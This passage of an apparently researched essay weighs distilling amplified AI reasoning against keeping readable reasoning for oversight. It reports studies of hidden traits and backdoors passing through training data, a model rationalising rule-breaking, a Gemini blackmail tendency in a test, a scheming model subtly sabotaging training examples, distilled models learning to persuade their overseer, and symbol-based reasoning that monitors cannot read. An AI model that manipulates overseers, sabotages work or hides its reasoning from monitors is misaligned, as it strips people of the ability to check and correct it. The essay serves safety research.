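Christiano replied that he uses a stronger definition of alignment, in which a model avoids harmful actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves both properties. Armstrong accepts that this kind of alignment could pass from round to round, but finds it much less intuitive that people could establish it in the first place. Even if each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it lasts falls to about 90% after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000.

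Armstrong also worries about manipulation. H can't examine a big problem alone and has to rely on summaries and predictions from copies of the model. These can push H towards almost any decision, even if every statement in them is true. A bias shared by all the copies would have the same effect, even if they didn't coordinate.

Distillation could make this worse. Suppose H runs several copies and stops as soon as one produces an appealing plan. Training then favours models that quickly produce plans H finds appealing, and after a few rounds they may become very good at persuading H. Re-running the slow process wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same arguments would persuade H again.

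Armstrong's last and least confident objection is that anyone who solved these problems would hardly need the method. If researchers could state exactly what people value, they could build that into an AI directly.

One commenter on the essay argues that the models need to be corrigible rather than learn human values, and that small errors in learning to be helpful and keep the user in control may do less damage than small errors in learning values. The commenter concedes that this advantage "may well be a mirage". Another commenter, who was working with Ought, says that amplification divides a problem into tasks people can understand, so people could trace a bad decision to the question where it went wrong, but adds that this "gets messy when things get distilled".

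Tracing a decision this way requires the slow process, so the reply is a reason to keep that process. But manipulation through summaries would be a danger even if nobody compiled anything. Armstrong's objections therefore reduce the value of a successful audit more than they weaken the case for compiling.

### Traits hidden in the training data

A compiled model can match its teacher's answers on every audited question and still have learned something that none of those questions test. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case of this, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about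 the animal. After training, it often named that animal as its favourite.

The strength of the effect varies widely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model of about seven billion weights on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. One version of the student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and another did so only 3% of the time. The two versions differed in how freely training could change the weights.

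Auditing the student's number lists wouldn't expose this preference, because the student would match its teacher. It acquired the preference by learning to do so.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, offer an explanation, worked out for a simpler network with two sets of outputs. One set does a task, and the other does nothing useful. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step on the task, and the student takes one small step towards copying the teacher's useless outputs. The student's task outputs then change by approximately

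Δz ≈ −c M Mᵀ g,

where g is the direction in which the teacher's task loss rises fastest, c is a positive constant and M is a matrix that depends on the shared weights and the inputs. Because gᵀMMᵀg = ‖Mᵀg‖² can't be negative, the student's change never points against the teacher's improvement. The student therefore tends to get better at a task it has never seen. If the two networks start with different weights, two unrelated matrices replace M and Mᵀ, and the change can go in any direction. Real training takes many steps, which weakens the guarantee.

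Researchers disagree about how easily this happens in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a lightweight method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when its prompt identified it as ChatGPT, as in training, but in only 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

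Feng and colleagues dispute the LoRA explanation. Their student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, while the one whose weights were all trained did so 3% of the time. But training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when the researchers used 500,000 different examples, an effect they didn't get by repeating a small dataset. These figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does, because the researchers reported results at the training speed that produced the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherently.

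In their experiments, using small adapters or penalising large changes to the weights made the student more likely to pick up the preference, even though developers often use both measures to keep training from altering a model too much. Perhaps this happened because learning to love cats is a simple change that accounts for many small patterns in the numbers at once.

### Traits that leave faint traces

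Some traits pass between models that don't share weights. In phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Filters remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference, but student models from other families can still acquire it from the rest. Feng and colleagues report that the remaining answers contain subtle traces of it, which people and language models can often identify.

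*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests a better way to look for them. The researchers compared the vocabulary of a whole dataset with that of a clean model's answers to the same prompts. When they had a clean version of the teacher, a word related to the hidden preference was almost always among the 20 closest matches. The signal was in the dataset as a whole, so an auditor who checked answers one at a time could have missed it. Real datasets would be harder, because the test datasets contained only biased answers, with one bias each.

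A language model can also pass on a bad way of reasoning. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised breaking a rule against them. Six student models were trained on reasoning and answers from either this teacher or the original Qwen3.5-9B. Each teacher supplied three datasets: dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, dilemmas in which a rule required the safe choice, and a mixture with 90% everyday tasks. The biased teacher's students also learned to rationalise, and could do so even when no answer in their training data broke a rule. Students based on Gemma and Llama models learned it too, so the transfer doesn't depend on sharing the teacher's weights.

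The experiment shows that a developer who removes every rule violation from a dataset may still pass on the habit that causes violations. But it wasn't a case of compiling, because the students learned from the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. The teacher's preference for gambles would have been visible in that reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show whether the answers alone would have passed it on.

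*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar problem in Google's Gemini. Two of Gemini's traits, confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that had written its training answers. Having a different model answer the same prompts got rid of both traits, while removing a small set of prompts from the data did not.

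### Traits that distillation removes

Distillation can also fail to pass on unwanted abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights.

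Both students learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. The researchers then trained each on some Korean. The formerly bilingual student recovered its Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Both students would have passed a comparison with the teacher's outputs almost equally well, even though one still had most of what it needed to use Korean.

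The method also works with an imperfect teacher. Lee and colleagues took models that had learned to suppress an ability, which a little training would normally restore, and distilled them into networks with random weights. The new networks were much slower to recover the ability. In a variant called UNDO, the student starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN.

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 for an undamaged copy to 1 for a complete restart. More damage removes the ability more thoroughly but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation. It worked less well on a larger model and knowledge relevant to weapons. General test scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar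 trade-off, perhaps because the researchers were limited to a short distillation run.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers using distillation to remove misalignment. A capable model may learn to scheme because its training rewarded cheating. Once it has the skills, a developer can have it produce examples without cheating and train a weaker, trustworthy model on them. This fails if the capable model sabotages the examples too subtly for the developer to catch. The paper suggests questioning the weaker model throughout training, since it may come to understand the sabotage before it becomes misaligned enough to lie about it.

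### What determines the outcome

So far, the student's starting weights and the content of its training data seem to matter most.

| Student starts from | Training data | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's base model | no readable trace of a preference | the preference sometimes transfers, more often with small adapters or many examples |
| A different model | faint or visible traces of a trait | the trait can transfer |
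| A model that has the unwanted ability | no use of the ability | the ability disappears from view but comes back quickly with training |
| Random weights | no use of the ability | the ability is largely gone |

The kind of trait probably matters too. A model that already knows about animals needs only a small change to name a favourite, while speaking Korean takes much more learning, which English text doesn't provide. But nobody has established exactly which traits transfer, and Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that subliminal learning can transfer some learned abilities and hidden backdoors.

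Iterated amplification, as run in the 2018 experiments, falls into the riskier category. X learns from answers that depend on its own recent outputs, so it shares nearly all its weights with part of its teacher. A developer could restart X from random weights every few rounds, or damage it as UNDO does, and then compile the slow process again. This should remove abilities that the training answers never use, but it wouldn't remove a bias that affects those answers. Redwood Research also warns that even clean answers may contain enough information about the old model for training to rebuild a similar one.

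## What speed and cost buy

A developer pays for compiling once, in training, and saves something on every question afterwards. If training costs T, the slow process costs s per question and the compiled model costs c, the developer breaks even after

n = T / (s − c)

questions. In the permutation example, the fully expanded tree takes 127 calls and X takes one, so compiling saves 126 calls per question.

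Christiano and colleagues don't report how much computation training took in calls, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose X trained on 30 million examples, in line with the tens of millions that ordinary training needed. Learning from an example takes about three times as much computation as answering a question, and generating the training answers roughly doubles the total. T is then about 180 million calls, and compiling starts to save computation overall after about 1.4 million questions. Over ten million questions, it would save about 85%.

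The example overstates the benefit of compiling, because a short program could follow an item through 64 lookups without a tree. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their decompositions is efficient when run directly. No short program exists for a transit comparison, so a developer who doesn't compile has to run the tree.

If a developer runs the whole slow process to produce each of N training answers, as iterated amplification avoids doing, T is at least N × s, so the break-even point is always above N. With ten thousand training answers, for example, the compiled model must answer more than ten thousand further questions to break even.

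### The price of audits

Auditing a random fraction f of the answers raises the average compute per question to c + f × s. With f = 1%, the permutation example uses 1 + 0.01 × 127 = 2.27 calls per question, still far below 127, and the break-even point rises by about 1%. Audits would cancel the saving only if the developer checked more than 99% of the answers. They add no delay for users because they can run after the model has answered.

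Deeper trees are different. The table gives the average number of calls per question when a developer audits 1% of the answers at different levels of detail.

| What each audit covers | 2 subquestions, 6 levels | 10 subquestions, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| The question and its immediate subquestions | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| One path down to the lookups | 1.13 | 2.01 |
| The full tree | 2.27 | 111,111,112 |

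The cheaper audits can miss mistakes that X makes consistently, but for a deep tree a developer can't afford anything else.

People's time limits auditing before computing does. Auditing 1% of a million answers means reading 10,000 trees of 127 questions each, which would take more than five working years at 30 seconds a question. If 1% of those trees give a different answer from the compiled model's, and people read only those, the reading takes about 106 hours.

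### Why amplification needs distillation

Without distillation, the cost of an answer grows exponentially with the depth of the question tree. If a call costs a hundredth of a cent, a tree with ten subquestions per question costs $111 at six levels and $1.1 million at ten. With distillation, each training answer takes three to ten calls however deep the implied tree is, so an extra level requires some more training but doesn't multiply the cost of every answer by ten.

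Distillation also lets a developer benefit from very inefficient collaboration between copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues point out that training can use the improvement even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one. Repeating that step ten times without distilling would take ten billion copies to do about 2.6 times as well as one (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Distilling after each round keeps the number of copies needed at ten per round.

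In *desiderata for ai alignment*, Christiano also argues that a developer can't adopt an inefficient safety method alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the greatest risk. Governments could require every developer to accept the loss of efficiency, but that is hard within a country and harder between countries, since a cautious country could fall behind a reckless one. Christiano expects society to give up some efficiency for control, but thinks coordination gets harder as the loss grows. The essay's test is that the share of resources used to keep AI systems safe should fall towards zero as the systems become more powerful.

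Audits can pass this test under favourable conditions. As long as the model and the mix of questions stay the same, 3,000 clean audits give the same error bound whether the model answers a million questions or 100 million. In the permutation example, those audits take 381,000 calls, which adds 0.38 calls per question over a million questions and 0.004 over 100 million. Writing out the reasoning for every answer can't pass the test this way, because each new question requires more computation.

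Competition can also favour a more expensive system if it performs better. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates a system's performance from its cost and how soon it is available. Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens because the extra text improves their performance, and customers pay for it. As long as that continues, a developer who keeps written reasoning gives up some speed and money but gains performance. Competition starts to work against readable reasoning when a compiled or hidden version performs equally well.

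### How much accuracy the savings cost

Some hidden methods have nearly reached that point on small models and easy problems. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column below is calculated from the paper's results, counting each hidden step as one token.

| Method | Accuracy | Steps before the answer | Speed | Tokens saved per extra mistake |
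|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 46.9% | 26 | 1× | – |
| Stepwise internalisation | 32.1% | 2 | 13.5× | 162 |
| COCONUT | 36.8% | 2 | 12.0× | 236 |
| CODI | 43.8% | 2 | 13.4× | 759 |
| System-1.5 | 46.7% | 2 | 20.3× | 8,571 |

CODI, for example, saves 24 tokens per question but makes about three more mistakes per hundred questions. That is 759 tokens saved for each extra mistake, worth less than a cent at $10 per million tokens. Unless mistakes are almost harmless, the money saved doesn't justify them, though the added speed might.

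System-1.5 avoids most of the accuracy loss. It answers about four fewer questions correctly than written reasoning on a test of 1,319, a difference that could easily be chance. It gets its extra speed by running easy steps through only a few layers of the network and harder steps through more. Wang and colleagues also report speedups of 26 to 56 times on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. But every method there, including written reasoning, scored below 50%, so those speedups are weak evidence of what happens to reasoning that works.

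Earlier methods for hidden reasoning fell further behind written reasoning as models grew beyond about a billion weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a method, LOTUS, that came within one percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8K with a Llama model of about three billion weights. LOTUS sets aside a block of hidden positions for each reasoning step and runs the network over all the blocks at once, several times. Training pushes each position to predict the corresponding token of a written solution. The thinking phase became 2.5 times as fast when the written solutions were bare calculations and 6.9 times as fast when they were in full sentences.

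LOTUS saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic. It generally has at least as many hidden positions as the written solution has tokens, and it processes each position repeatedly. It is faster because it processes the positions in parallel, which modern chips handle well.

It also leaves more of the reasoning readable than most hidden methods do. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) notes that those methods offer few ways to inspect their intermediate states. Fan and colleagues could read most of the expected steps directly from the hidden positions, along with some valid alternatives that weren't in the training data. But the model never uses the readout when it answers, so a correct readout doesn't prove that the answer depends on those steps, as with SIM-CoT's decoder.

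The delay still falls in larger models, though less. *LoRi* (2026) measured answers about 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning with a Llama model of one billion weights, and 5.1 times as fast with the three-billion and eight-billion-weight versions.

A model can also reason in written symbols that aren't words. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave language models a set of new symbols with no prior meaning. In one stage of training, the model could use a written solution when producing the symbols, but only the question and the symbols when producing the answer, so the symbols had to carry whatever was useful from the solution. The models then needed up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, with comparable results in mathematics, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts. An eight-step written solution to a problem about a car's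 return journey became a short string of letters such as "C AE F A BB D". A monitor can record every symbol without revealing what any of them means. The symbols wouldn't count as readable tokens under Sheffield and colleagues' rule.

### A readable substitute for the weights

A developer might accept an opaque model more easily if people could at least read the knowledge behind its answers. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed storing what a model learns from data in a text, Z, which could contain forecasting rules, background assumptions and estimates. A person takes Z as given and predicts the answer y to each question x. The best Z is the one that maximises

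log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible the person finds the text, and the sum runs over past questions with known answers. Suppose one text has a prior probability of 10% and gives each of ten past outcomes a probability of 0.5, for a score of −9.2. A less plausible text, with a prior of 1%, gives each outcome a probability of 0.9 and scores higher, at −5.7.

A network then learns to imitate the person's predictions, which makes answering fast. This is still distillation, but the lessons from the data remain in Z.

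A few pages can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano therefore imagined Z as something like a library that people would consult in small pieces, with the help of amplification or debate. In a later comment under the essay, Christiano was less hopeful. The network's weights are already a compressed version of the data, so a competitive Z needn't be larger than them. But it would have to hold what the network had learned, and Christiano suspected that "z has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Reading even X's 28 million weights, at one per second, would take about four working years.

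Nobody has tested this suspicion at scale. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a later explanation of the idea, describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. If Christiano is right, compiling gives up less than it seems to, because no readable text would have performed as well as the weights. His remark concerns knowledge learned from data, though, not the steps that apply it. A transit model's knowledge of passenger behavior could be unreadable, and the model could still write down how it weighed reliability against cost.

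### The monitorability tax

Written reasoning is easier to justify if its drawbacks are moderate, and OpenAI has measured them for one approach, replacing a large model with a small one that writes more. The "monitorability tax" of this approach is the extra computation plus a slight loss of capability compared with spending that computation on longer reasoning by the large model.

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 200 tokens, and one with 10 billion weights needs 4,000 tokens to do equally well. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the small model uses twice as much computation in total. OpenAI didn't count waiting time, which could grow by much more than a factor of two because a model writes its tokens one at a time.

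In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Monitors also benefited more from extra time to think when they could read the reasoning.

The main doubt is whether the two models are equally capable. OpenAI matched them on mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects it used in their reinforcement learning. The larger model might be more reliable on unfamiliar work, in which case the tax would be higher than it looks. Still, a tax of this size is much easier to ask of every developer than a 127-fold one, and OpenAI says accepting it may become necessary as the stakes rise.

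### Between the slow process and the compiled model

Developers don't have to choose one method for every step and every question. For questions about 64 applications, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Average calls | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree for every question | 127 | every step |
| Compile only questions about 8 or fewer applications | 15 | the seven steps that combine subanswers |
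| Full tree for the most important 1% of questions | 2.26 | every step, for those questions only |
| Compile everything and audit 1% | 2.27 | a separate derivation for the sampled questions |
| Compile everything | 1 | the answer |

Compiling only the routine steps keeps the overall argument visible, which works well if the developer can tell which steps are routine. Wang and colleagues sort steps to decide how much computation each one gets. They treat a step as critical if it combines earlier results and as non-critical if it stands alone. That rule is sensible for saving computation but risky for deciding what people should see, because looking up the price of a tunnel stands alone, and a wrong price could decide the whole transit comparison. *CIRF* (2026) replaces passages of reasoning with tokens that each stand for a type of step, and lets a developer mix these with ordinary text. A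 reader could then follow the outline of the reasoning, but the details specific to the question would be hidden.

In *LaTER* (2026), the model explores in hidden states, then writes out a derivation to check the result. Without extra training, this cut the tokens used by Qwen3-14B by 16% to 32% on several tests. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, tokens fell from 15,730 to 10,661 while accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, or one more problem out of 30. With training, accuracy reached 80.0%. In mathematics, a reader loses little, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But in a transit comparison, the model might dismiss the best design for a bad reason during the hidden phase, then write only a good case for the runner-up.

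Keeping the slow process for high-stakes questions takes almost the same number of model calls as random audits, but people get the transcript before anyone acts on the answer. The slow process also produces the answer, so the transcript isn't a reconstruction. The weakness is that sorting can miss high-stakes questions. If 10,000 of a million questions concern safety and a fast classifier misses 5% of them, 500 get answers without readable reasoning. To catch more of them, a developer can lower the threshold and send 3% of all questions to the slow process, which raises the average to 4.78 calls per question.

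Compiling everything and storing the slow process for audits leaves the least to read about any particular answer. The developer can still investigate later if they also save H′ and the versions of X that supplied the subanswers. This takes little storage, about 110 megabytes for each copy of X.

OpenAI tried a lighter way to investigate answers afterward, for models that still write some reasoning. Researchers asked the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let a monitor read the reasoning it wrote in response, which was more revealing than its direct reply. The follow-up questions helped most when the original reasoning had been short, and they take computation only when someone has a reason to ask. The results are preliminary, and a model that wrote nothing the first time has no earlier reasoning to look back on.

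A developer can also combine sorting with audits. Sending 1% of questions to the slow process and auditing 1% of the rest takes about 3.5 calls per question. Those audits sample only questions the classifier labeled unimportant, so the developer can also use them to estimate how often it labels a dangerous question unimportant.
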